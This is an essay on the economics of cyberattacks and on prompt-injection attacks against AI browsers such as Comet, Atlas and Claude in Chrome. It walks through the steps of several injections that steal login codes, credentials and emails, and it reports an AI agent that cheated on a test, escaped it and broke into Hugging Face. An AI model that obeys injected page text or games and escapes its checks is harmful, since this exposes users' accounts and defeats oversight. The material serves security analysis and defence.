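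Herley thinks everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, even though these are conspicuous and so alert defenders and attract rival criminals. He would let ordinary users neglect non-scalable attacks whose profitable victims are rare, hard to recognize or hard to make money from. This tells users what to leave out, which he thought the textbook advice to match effort to value failed to do.

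### Finding the profitable few

An attacker who has to work on each victim needs to know whom to pick. Call a target viable if the attack would work and would pay more than it costs. Let d be the share of people who are viable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker can't see who is viable, only outward signs such as a person's occupation or postcode. When viable targets are rare, Bayes' theorem gives roughly:

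P(viable | sign) ≈ d × P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable)

If a share d of people are viable targets and a share T of attacks must succeed, the sign an attacker uses to choose targets must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, so T/d is 0.05 / 0.0001, or 500.

A million people would include 100 viable targets. Suppose all 100 show the sign, and so does one in 500 of the others. The attacker then goes after 100 viable targets and about 2,000 worthless ones, so roughly 1 attack in 21 succeeds. (This is just under 1 in 20 because the formula is approximate. The exact ratio needed is 526.) Without a sign to go by, only 1 attack in 10,000 would succeed.

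Signs that reliably identify viable targets are hard to find. Herley uses mammograms as a comparison. After decades of research and millions of examples, they detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients, so a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among people with cancer as among people without it. An attacker can reach a higher ratio by being choosier, but then misses more of the viable targets. If 1 person in 100,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 attack in 10 to succeed, the ratio has to be 10,000. Herley's example classifier can reach that only by passing over more than 99% of the viable targets. The attacker also needs a large collection of known victims to learn what victims look like.

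One of Herley's figures overstates the difficulty. He writes that signs which give a 90% chance of viability when 1 person in 100 is viable give only a 0.09% chance when 1 in 100,000 is. He gets this from the approximation, which breaks down for probabilities as high as 90%. The full theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still far too low for an attacker who needs 1 success in 20.

Defenders can make the search harder. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of the paper, suggests creating phantom bank accounts that look worth attacking but only waste attackers' effort.

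### Turning access into money

A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a route that can't be reversed. A mule can handle one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

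Criminals earned even less from other kinds of access when he wrote. They could sell control of a thousand infected computers for $100 to $180, or 10 to 18 cents each. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

This is the most dated part of the argument. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. According to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), gangs favoured prominent targets and the average payout had passed $2 million by 2025. Ransomware avoids the mule problem because the victim sends the money deliberately. So a vulnerability that is worthless to criminals can become valuable years later, without any change to the code, because someone has found a new way to make money from it.

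### Protection from the crowd

Florêncio and Herley explain why careless people so often escape. They compare an attacker who wants one particular person with an attacker who wants money from anyone. For an attack on N users, the expected profit is:

U = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. More effort by a user lowers that user's pᵢ.

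An attacker who targets only Alice picks the attack with the best chance of success for its cost, and so exploits her weakest link. But someone attacking many people needs an attack that is profitable on average across all of them, so Alice's weakest link matters only if enough others share it. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence because the attacker's return depends on the combined effort of everyone attacked.

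Suppose 1% of a million users have their dog's name as their password, and an attacker's program can find the dog's name for 5% of them. That gives the attacker access to 500 accounts. If each is worth $100 and banks stop 80% of the fraud, the attacker makes $10,000. But the attacker can't tell in advance which users are vulnerable, so the program has to search for the dog's name of all million users. At 10 cents per user, that costs $100,000. The 500 users are safe from this attack, despite their terrible passwords, because finding them costs more than the attacker would make by robbing them.

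Competition among attackers also reduces what each one gains. Florêncio and Herley note that the ten most common passwords in one leaked collection opened about 2% of accounts. Any attacker can try those passwords, so many will break into the same accounts and have to share whatever is there.

An attack may also go unused because criminals have an easier way to get the same money. Researchers found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European bank card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN.

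*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. Suppose an attacker makes $1 per victim and can reach a tenth of a program's users. If the program has 10 million users and the exploit costs $500,000, the attacker makes a profit of $500,000. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users might cost only $20,000, but it would bring in $1,000, a loss of $19,000. Flaws in programs with few users can therefore be unprofitable even when they are easy to exploit, which probably helps explain why only a small share of published flaws have recorded attacks.

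These models rest on illustrative numbers and the broad observation that most people escape harm. They don't estimate how many flaws are unprofitable to exploit, but they explain how an attack can be easy to demonstrate on one victim and still be rare in the wild.

### The attacker who finds everything

In *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) questions an assumption about attackers' ingenuity rather than their budgets. Shannon's theory allowed the enemy unlimited computing power. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman limited the enemy to a feasible amount of computing, which made modern cryptography possible. But cryptographers still tacitly assume that if a feasible method of breaking a system exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer", and asks whether it is any more realistic to assume that someone will eventually find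 every feasible method than to assume unlimited computing power.

Johnston's experience with security devices supports the objection, since his team kept finding flaws that other assessors had missed. Pavlovic also disputes the principle that defenders must cover every route while attackers need only one. He accepts that it applies to keeping attackers out of a fortress, but argues that the advantage reverses once an attacker is inside, because the attacker has to hide every trace and the defender needs to notice only one.

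A cryptographer can safely make this assumption even if it is unrealistic, as with Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the design. It is much less reliable as a forecast that someone will find a particular flaw in a particular program, though Pavlovic concedes that hackers' continuing successes seem to justify it.

### Claims that nobody can test

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, returns to the problem that "eventually" has no deadline. He reports that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A believer in the maxim could answer that the attack hadn't happened yet.

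He argues that security advice often confuses what is sufficient with what is necessary. A random password of more than 40 characters may be sufficient to stop guessing. No observation can show that a shorter one will never fail, so nobody can refute the claim that the longer one is *necessary*, and the list of requirements only grows.

The requirements can then become impossible to meet. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from exposing another. But Herley cites a calculation that a user with 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password, would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which password belongs to which account takes about 525 more.

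Softer advice, such as "changing your password regularly improves security", has the same problem. If people who follow it fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can still say that the measure may be a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, that attackers may be using an easier route for now, or that the attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of users could detect a difference. Herley grants that any of these may be true. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference under those conditions would count against it.

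The same remedy would make the maxim testable. For example, anyone could check a prediction that attackers will exploit at least half of a product's critical flaws within two years of publication. Herley's argument doesn't show that the maxim is false or that designing for the worst case is unwise. Blocking every possible attack is still enough to make a system secure. But if an engineer demands a burdensome precaution because attackers will "eventually" exploit a flaw, no evidence could refute that reason, and the engineer could use it to demand any other precaution.

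### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his model to attackers who want money, and calls the traditional threat model appropriate in high-assurance settings, where failure would be intolerable. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who know their victims, who want revenge or fame, or who run long campaigns against chosen organizations. They agree that anyone facing such an attacker can't safely neglect any defence. A government ministry or an activist with powerful enemies therefore can't rely much on the sum-of-effort argument.

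*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that criminals seeking profit avoid infrastructure that many financial institutions share, because it is well defended and attacking it invites retaliation. They go for softer targets instead. A state preparing to cause disruption may hardly care about the effort or the retaliation. Past attacks were mostly crimes that the financial system absorbed, so they are a poor guide to the worst case. More years of data on such attacks wouldn't help much, because the attackers' motives differed from those of a state seeking disruption.

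Some buyers of exploits have very large budgets. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* reports that the exploit broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone, and up to $3 million for one against Chrome. These prices make sense for a buyer who expects to use the exploit on a few very valuable targets.

An attacker may also be an AI agent rather than a person with a motive. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Akamai, the agent was trying to cheat on the test and took 17,600 recorded actions.

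These cases show that a flaw can endanger some people even when exploiting it is unprofitable. They don't support the strictest reading of the maxim, though, because even an attacker with unlimited money usually needs only one way in.

### What cheaper attacks change

Herley said cost was the main thing holding attackers back, so a large fall in cost would weaken his whole argument. In his example, the attacker needed 1 success in 20 and a sign 500 times as common among viable targets as among other targets. If the cost of each attack falls to a hundredth and the gain stays the same, the attacker can break even with 1 success in 2,000. The sign then needs to be only 5 times as common, which is less than the mammogram's 14.5. If the cost falls to a five-hundredth, the attacker needs no sign and can choose targets at random. The share of viable targets would probably rise too, because victims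 with little to steal would become worth attacking.

That calculation holds only if the whole cost falls. Suppose an attack costs $100, of which $80 pays for skilled labour and $20 for moving the stolen money. If the labour became free, the attack would still cost $20, so the attacker would need 1 success in 100 and a sign 100 times as common. How much AI helps attackers therefore depends on which costs it removes.

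Carlini and colleagues argue that language models free attackers from having to choose between working hard on a few valuable targets and running the same simple attack on millions of people. A model can read each victim's files and tailor the attack to that person, so much of the work that Herley counted as non-scalable becomes scalable. Models can also look for easy flaws in programs with only a few thousand users, where a human's time would cost more than an attacker could earn from the flaw.

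Researchers tested part of this argument on half a million emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, with less than 5% wrong. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest model services cost $60 to $100, so they estimated that the model was worth using only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. A model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which an attacker could use for blackmail. In May 2025 the researchers judged models less capable than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That judgement is now out of date, which strengthens their economic argument.

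*Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish. Each run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cost around $0.70. At that price, small victims become worth attacking. But one run against each of Herley's two billion users would cost $1.4 billion, so attackers who pay these prices would still have to choose their targets. A smaller model on the attacker's own hardware would avoid the per-run fee. The $0.70 also leaves out the cost of breaking into the victim's machine and handling the ransom.

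*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attacks with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. AI increases the number of attacks in most of its scenarios, but current AI reduces it in the scenario with the most capable spies. These estimates come from risk models rather than counts of attacks.

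### From publication to exploit

Attackers earn less the longer they take to exploit a published flaw, because owners patch their machines in the meantime. Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 machines, owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, and each unpatched machine is worth $1 to an attacker. An exploit that costs $40,000 loses money if it is ready 60 days after publication, when 25,000 vulnerable machines remain. If it is ready after two days, about 95,000 remain and it makes about $55,000 in profit. Writing exploits faster can therefore make a flaw worth attacking even if the exploit costs the same.

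Publishing vulnerabilities sped up attacks long before AI did. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attacks on 333 vulnerabilities from 2006 and 2007, using alerts from about 960 firms. When someone disclosed a vulnerability to the public immediately, attacks spread about 12 days sooner, and a given firm's risk of a first attack rose by an estimated 49.7%. Total attack volume fell by about 3.6%, perhaps because defenders also reacted faster. Attackers also seemed to build their tools with help from published attack signatures, which defenders use to recognize attacks.

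AI can now do much of the work of turning a published flaw into an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports benchmarks in which leading models, told which machine was vulnerable and given a general description of the CVE, sometimes broke in without further human help. This lets people who couldn't write an exploit themselves attack a flaw soon after its publication.

This had not clearly increased early exploitation by mid-2026, when VulnCheck counted about as many flaws exploited within 31 days of publication as it had two years earlier. Its list has grown faster since then, which may be an early sign of change. But a shorter delay alone would not support the maxim, because attackers may only be exploiting the same flaws sooner.

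### Intrusions run by AI

Attackers have also used AI against real targets. On 28 November 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intruder go from first access to administrator rights in an Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes. Several signs suggested that language models had sped up the attack by helping to explore the account, write code and make decisions. The intruder didn't need a sophisticated exploit, because someone had left credentials in publicly readable storage, the sort of management blunder that Anderson and Needham described thirty years earlier.

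A year later, an AI agent spent two weeks trying to break into the servers of Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, but did not attack the browser itself. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent ran almost entirely on its own, using an open-source tool called CAIRN. It was looking for credentials that would let its operator run two of the latest AI models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting them.

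The agent used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxies, which hide where traffic comes from. Whenever Perplexity's limits slowed one account, the agent switched to a new one. It once sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It guessed 28,000 addresses for Perplexity's programming interfaces and looked 3,681 times for stored files that might contain passwords.

The agent also tried to make Perplexity's link-fetching features visit an internal Amazon address that provides cloud credentials. When Perplexity's server blocked the address, the agent wrote it in other number formats and hid it behind redirects. It also tried a domain name that pointed to a harmless address during the safety check and to the internal one afterwards. These attempts all failed because the server checked the address when it connected.

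Investigators found an exposed server with more than 10,000 files from the campaign, including records of attacks on two other companies. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent stole secrets from both.

This is the persistent attacker, Mallory, whom Herley thought most people would never face. One operator can now run a patient attacker against several companies at once, so the number of skilled criminals no longer limits how many targets face such an attacker. The thief also doesn't have to get money out of a bank, because stolen access to AI models is useful directly, perhaps for running more attacks. But Perplexity is a prominent company with valuable credentials, and the case doesn't show that ordinary users face anything similar.

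It also shows that making many attempts doesn't help against a defence that blocks them all. *AI Attack Slop*, by Herring, reports that data from his security company, WitFoo, contain many more attacks, launched faster, but none more inventive than amateurs' earlier efforts. A security vendor sees only some attacks, and the Hugging Face break-in is hard to dismiss as amateur work. Even if Herring is right about most attacks, unoriginal ones can still exploit known flaws. Vauda argues that when attackers lose almost nothing by failing, they can stop selecting targets carefully and just make more attempts. That would mostly endanger people who used to be protected by the number of other potential targets, such as the 500 users with their dogs' names as passwords.

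### When the maxim holds for a single flaw

Whether attackers eventually exploit a flaw depends partly on how long it stays open. They have little time if the program's owners patch it within a week, but a flaw in equipment that nobody can update may stay open for decades. An attacker must also discover the flaw or read about it, and be able to reach it.

Someone must then have a reason to use the flaw. For a criminal, the expected gain has to exceed the full cost of the attack, including finding victims and collecting the money. This is most likely when the flaw is in a popular product, one exploit works on every copy, and access is valuable in itself. A state or a saboteur may only need the flaw to give access to the system they are targeting. In either case, the attacker must not have an easier way to achieve the same goal.

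These conditions have to last. If they keep the monthly hazard at 5% or more, the chance of exploitation reaches 90% within 45 months. At 20% or more, it takes at most 11 months. If the hazard is exactly 5% but the owner repairs the flaw after six months, the chance that anyone ever exploits it is only 26%. An engineer has to repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for example after someone closes an easier route.

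## How an AI browser can be turned against its user

AI browsers are vulnerable to prompt injection, a publicly known weakness. An attacker can reach an AI browser by posting a comment on any page that its user might ask it to read.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user reading a Reddit discussion clicks the browser's "summarize" button. The browser sends the page's text to a language model along with the user's request, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. If a comment contains instructions written for the model, they are in that sequence too.

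The browser's maker can put labels around the page's text and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the labels are only more text, and training makes the model likely but not certain to respect them. The model can't reliably tell which instructions are the user's, so it may treat a stranger's comment as part of the user's request.

The model then chooses an action, such as opening a page or typing in a box, and the browser carries it out. The browser also holds the user's cookies, small pieces of data that a site issues at login and the browser sends back with every request so that the site recognizes the user. When the agent opens the user's email, the email site receives what looks like a normal request from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent as clicking and typing in the browser "just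 as you would", and acknowledges that this makes it a more valuable target.

Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib at Brave made the Comet finding that Willison relayed, and demonstrated the full attack in the summer of 2025. They put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Once the user clicked "summarize", Comet's agent carried out the rest of the attack without further action from the user. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address, and began a new login with it, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where an attacker could use them to take over the account.

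The attacker didn't need to control Reddit, Gmail or Perplexity's login page. All three worked normally. Reddit displayed a comment, Gmail showed a logged-in user an email, and Perplexity sent a code to the right address.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July, and Perplexity put in a fix two days later. The next day, Brave found that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the attack seemed to have stopped working, so Chaikin and Sahib published a week later. They then tested further and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem.

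### The boundary between websites

An ordinary browser prevents websites from interfering with one another by enforcing the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly a website, defined by the protocol (such as https), domain name and port number in its address. Under the policy, code from one origin can't read another's pages or cookies. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code can't see the user's balance. The same rule applies when one page contains another in a frame, as when a news site displays an ad from another company's site.

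The policy restricts websites but not users, so a person can copy an account number from the bank's tab and paste it anywhere. An agent that works across sites has the same freedom, which it needs for tasks such as comparing prices in two shops. An attacker who controls the agent through a web page can therefore get round the policy. The browser still stops the page's code from reading the bank's site, but the agent can read it and send the attacker what it finds.

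Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) says that such attacks make the same-origin policy "irrelevant". That is fair for attacks that go through the agent, but the policy still blocks older attacks in which one site's code tries to read another site directly.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven AI browsers handle this boundary. In January and February 2026, they built web pages containing frames from other sites and asked each browser's agent to summarize the pages. They also asked each agent to type text into a page, and then to follow a page's instructions.

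| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Types when the user asks | Types when the page instructs it to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
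| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas in agent mode was the only product that did all three without asking, and the only one on which the researchers completed a theft. In one version, a page stole text from a frame inside it. This is the harder version to use in practice, because sites that hold secrets now generally don't show them in frames on other sites' pages. In the other version, a frame stole text from the page around it, which is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could use this method to read the page it appears on.

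Chrome, Claude and Comet also gave their agents enough access for the attack, but their models refused the page's instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. They tried only a simple instruction, so the refusals are weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

The test of page instructions also made the attack easier, because the user had asked the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The study is therefore good evidence of where data can go in each browser, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could hijack an agent whose user had asked for something else.

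The safest products in the table could do the least. When a user clicked Firefox's summary button, the browser gave the model only the text of the main page, so the model couldn't leak text from embedded frames. Edge's Copilot freely read other open tabs but couldn't act on pages. At the other extreme, Claude could run its own code inside any page, and both Claude and Atlas's agent mode could read passwords that appeared on screen as dots.

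Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. According to a June 2026 University of Washington news release, Perplexity declined the report, and neither Anthropic nor the makers of Firefox responded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid AI browsers for now.

### Leaks without a hijack

Information can also cross between sites through an agent's memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test pages each named animals that a fictional Alice liked. When they asked Comet near the end of their experiments which animals Alice liked, it gave a list compiled from past pages and conversations. Some of the agents would probably have added a false entry to such a list if the user had earlier asked them to summarize a malicious page.

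A fake banking site could plant a false phone number in the same way. The agent might recognize the site as fake at first, but later forget where the number came from and offer it when the user asks how to call the bank. The agent only has to read the page, which doesn't need to contain hidden instructions.

An agent's ordinary choices can reveal secrets too. *AgentTell* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of leak, which can happen without malicious text and with the same-origin policy intact. Suppose an agent learns from a clinic's site that its user is pregnant, then avoids certain products while shopping for the user elsewhere. The shop could guess the reason from the agent's clicks. Stopping every prompt injection would not prevent this leak.

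### Trust zones and data theft

Trail of Bits published a more general analysis in January 2026, after breaking into several AI browsers. It didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't check which of the flaws still work.

The analysis divides a user's data and the systems around it into four trust zones. The first is the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working information. The second is the servers that run the model, which usually belong to another company. The third is the websites the user visits, each of which should be isolated from the rest. The fourth is the wider internet, including the attacker's pages.

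An agent's tools move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits identifies four movements that can be dangerous:

- *Injection* brings untrusted text into the chat context, for example when the agent fetches a web page or opens a PDF.
- *Context in* brings private data into the chat context from sites the user visits, or from the browsing history.
- *Context out* uses the contents of the chat in a request to the outside world, where an attacker may be able to observe it.
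- *Reverse context in* uses the contents of the chat to change something on the user's side, for example by logging in to a site or adding a page to the browsing history.

Each can be part of a legitimate task. An agent that books a flight has to read an airline's page, look at the user's calendar and send the airline a name. The danger comes from combining movements under an attacker's control, as the researchers showed:

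| Movements combined | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- |
| Injection | Made an agent answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Injection, reverse context in | Silently logged the user in to an account that the attacker controlled |
| Injection, context out | Sent the contents of the chat to the attacker |
| Injection, context in, context out | Fetched private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it to the attacker |

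A user who doesn't notice that the silent login has switched them to the attacker's account may type private information into it.

The theft in the last row needs all three movements, so blocking any one would stop it. For example, an agent without the user's cookies can't fetch the user's private data. Context out is hard to block because almost any request can carry information. When a browser allowed requests only to approved sites, the researchers hid data in the lookups a computer makes to find a site's address. They also leaked data through unusual search terms that an attacker could monitor.

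Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two older attacks on websites. One is cross-site scripting, in which a site displays a stranger's text without making sure that browsers treat it as text. Any code in it then runs in each visitor's browser with the site's own privileges. Prompt injection similarly turns data into instructions. For example, the researchers sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out.

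In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as an order to transfer money. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the request looks genuine. Trail of Bits used an AI browser to steal data from a logged-in site, and calls the attack "functionally identical" to cross-site request forgery. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because a hijacked agent can read the site's reply and pass it to the attacker. The same-origin policy normally prevents a page that forges a request from reading the reply.

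Many AI browsers are also weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source code that they and Chrome are built on. An attacker who steers the agent to a malicious page could exploit an ordinary published flaw to take over the browser itself.

### Early tests of Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, and people published attacks on it within days. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which buttons on a web page secretly replaced the contents of the clipboard when the agent clicked them, without the agent having to obey any hidden text. A user who later pasted a link could end up on a phishing site.

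In a test that Futurism reported, instructions in a document made Atlas respond "Trust No AI". This was harmless, but it showed that a document's author could control the output. The security researcher Johann Rehberger judged that OpenAI's guardrails made exploitation harder, but that carefully written content could still succeed. Atlas resisted some attempts. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's later tests, for instance, its ordinary mode asked for permission before typing what a page told it to.

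The security firm NeuralTrust found that attackers could exploit Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the model. If a string resembled an address but wasn't a valid one, Atlas treated it as a request from the user. Futurism reports that an attacker could use this to make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive. NeuralTrust recommended that Atlas refuse ambiguous strings. Perfectly separating the user's text from web pages' text wouldn't have prevented this attack, because Atlas treated the attacker's text as the user's.

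Other browsers had similar problems. The same month, Brave revealed that Perplexity's Comet would follow instructions hidden in an image when a user took a screenshot of it. In Fellou, another AI browser, merely visiting a malicious page could set off an attack. Brave had told Perplexity about the flaw in Comet three weeks earlier and Fellou's makers about theirs two months earlier.

### BioShocking

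In June 2026, LayerX described an attack called BioShocking, named after a video game whose hero is brainwashed into a false reality. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked six AI tools to solve it. Once an agent had learned that wrong answers won the game, the puzzle sent it to a page that redirected to the user's private code repository on GitHub. The agent copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the attacker as its next move in the game.

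The six tools were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six leaked the harmless credentials that LayerX had planted. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of the agents recognized the theft as a violation of its rules.

LayerX had reported the attack to the makers between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX found that the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond.

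LayerX doesn't say how many attempts its six-out-of-six result took, so the result isn't a success rate. The attack also requires a user to ask the agent to play a game on a stranger's page, which is less common than asking for a summary. However, LayerX thinks prompt injection or false entries in the agent's memory could create the same kind of false reality.

### From one comment to a whole machine

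The most extensive demonstrations came from the security company Zenity, which presented them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. They covered Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, according to CTech. Several of the attacks begin when a user gives the agent an everyday task, although Zenity advertises the attacks in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* as needing no clicks.

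In the Atlas attack, the researchers left a comment with a link under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment diverted the agent to a malicious page. The agent then opened WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. OpenAI had found no complete attack of this sort in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report. The attack is also scalable in Herley's sense, because one comment can affect every Atlas user who gives the agent a task involving that post.

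In another version, Atlas filled the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. An OpenAI restriction stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button but didn't cover ordering through Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, so Atlas asked Rufus to place the order.

The attack on Claude began with an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarize the inbox, it sent copies of the user's emails to the attacker and shared the user's Google Drive. It also took over accounts on services including Slack and X by triggering logins or password resets and reading the verification codes in Gmail. Zenity says this worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

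SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Zenity had told OpenAI and Anthropic about these attacks by January 2026, but that the attacks remained unpatched in August. Anthropic had classified the report it received as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged the report it received but had no easy patch, because the attack relied on the agent's main purpose of reading web content and acting on it across a user's accounts.

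Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet's agent read files on the user's computer and take over the user's 1Password vault, which stores all their passwords. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent's access to local files. Zenity got past the block twice by writing the files' addresses in a slightly different form.

Zenity's remaining attacks reached programs running on the user's computer, which often trust any request from that computer. Through these programs, Comet and Gemini gave the attacker full control of the computer, and Edge corrupted a database. Gemini and Edge had tried to block access to such programs, but the researchers quickly bypassed the blocks. The researchers also planted false entries in the browsing history, which the agents later treated as facts about the user. In one test, this led Gemini to delete running servers from the victim's cloud account.

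In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's Michael Bargury (2026) argues that these weaknesses are "design choices, not vulnerabilities", and that the makers rely mainly on training their models to behave safely. A design choice can still be a vulnerability, but his distinction helps explain why the makers blocked some attacks quickly and left others possible. Perplexity could block access to local files without spoiling its product, but OpenAI would spoil Atlas by stopping it from acting on what it reads.

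### Attacks that use ordinary software flaws

Attackers can also take over an AI browser without manipulating the model. In September 2026, the security firm Forever Security described BragJack, an attack on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude extension. The part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from a single trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). A malicious browser extension could insert code into that page and use it to send commands as if they came from the company.

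The extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. It gained control of the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. In Comet, it could also read local files. But the attack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's extension, which is a much harder condition to meet than reading a page with a malicious comment.

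Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Only these two received CVE identifiers, so most exploitation statistics would probably not include any criminal use of the flaws in the other three products.

The most recent demonstration involves Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse opens web pages on a separate cloud computer for each user and acts through the accounts the user connects to it. Its designers assumed someone might hijack the agent, so they kept passwords out of its reach and made all outgoing data pass through a monitor.

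The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the security firm NebuSec nevertheless used one malicious page to extract a user's private conversations without triggering an approval prompt. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux operating system to take over the user's whole cloud machine, including the monitor and the stored credentials. They didn't reach other users' machines. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the flaws before publication, though Meta hasn't confirmed this.

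### Can anyone block prompt injection as a class?

Schneier argues that language models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data. He says there are infinitely many prompt injection attacks, with "no way to block them as a class". He thinks a solution will require new fundamental science.

A program can block infinitely many attacks if it can recognize the danger from the form of the input, without understanding it, so the number of attacks isn't the real difficulty. For example, infinitely many names are too long for the address book's 64-character space, but one length check stops them all. Similarly, a website can prevent a lot of cross-site scripting by converting the characters that mark the start of code into harmless equivalents.

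Whether a sentence is a prompt injection depends on its meaning and on what the user wants, not on any particular character or phrase. "Send the latest invoice to this address" might come from a thief, or from a colleague whose emails the user wants the agent to handle.

BioShocking shows that even a perfect record of who wrote each sentence wouldn't be enough for an agent to decide which instructions to follow. The user had asked the agent to play the game, which required following the page's rules, so the agent had to judge which of the page's instructions fell within the user's request.

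Three of the agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested refused to follow a simple instruction on a page, so models have some ability to tell commands from data, though not a reliable one. Schneier therefore overstates his case when he says they have "no ability" to do this. But OpenAI largely agrees with him about the outlook. When Atlas came out, the company's security chief called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", and in December, Nolan (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. OpenAI sells an AI browser, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

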